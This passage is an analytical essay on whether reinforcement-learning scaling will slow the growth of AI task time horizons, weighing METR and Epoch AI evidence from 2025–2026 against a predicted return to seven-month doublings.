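If reinforcement learning explains why time horizons have grown faster since 2024, the faster pace might not last. Josh You explained why in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* in May 2025. OpenAI had increased its reasoning compute tenfold between o1 and o3, in about four months, which was possible because the starting amount was small compared with its total training budget. If developers kept up this rate of increase, reinforcement learning would take up a large part of the budget, perhaps within a year, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

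The slowdown would be abrupt. If a developer starts by spending 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and increases it tenfold every four months, the two are equal after eight months. Growth in reinforcement learning compute then falls from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. If capability rises with the logarithm of this compute, scaling it then adds a fifth as much capability each year.

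Some observers therefore expected the time horizon to return to its old pace, doubling about every seven months, in 2026 or 2027. We can test the 2026 date. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. By November 2026, doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 17 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months to about 53. According to Faisal, the reported horizon for recent models is about a work week. Taking a work week as 40 hours, that is much closer to the fast trend on a logarithmic scale.

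This is good evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but not proof, because METR estimated most of the human times for its longest tasks. If those estimates were twice the true times, the horizon would be 20 hours, close to what the slow trend predicts. The estimates could also be too low, in which case the horizon would be longer than reported.

Other measurements point to continued fast growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on four measures. On three, including METR's time horizon, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. If reinforcement learning had given models only a single boost, we would expect the jump without the steeper trend. But the analysis dates from April 2026, so it can't show how long the steeper trend will last.

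The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and it showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five submissions and no external tools, unlike the work that developers have been training models to do. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

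Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up, whereas the one-off argument implies a slowdown. METR estimates that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that the cause remains uncertain. Naam finds that horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. But that comparison measures horizons at an 80% success rate, which makes them sensitive to small changes in the results.

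The prediction of a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 therefore looks wrong so far. The reasoning behind it may still have been sound, because we don't know whether or when reinforcement learning stopped being a small part of training at the leading companies. They may still have had room to increase it. They may also have found other sources of progress in time, such as harder training tasks, larger base models and AI help with research. These explanations have different implications for the next few years, but they would all look much the same on METR's chart.
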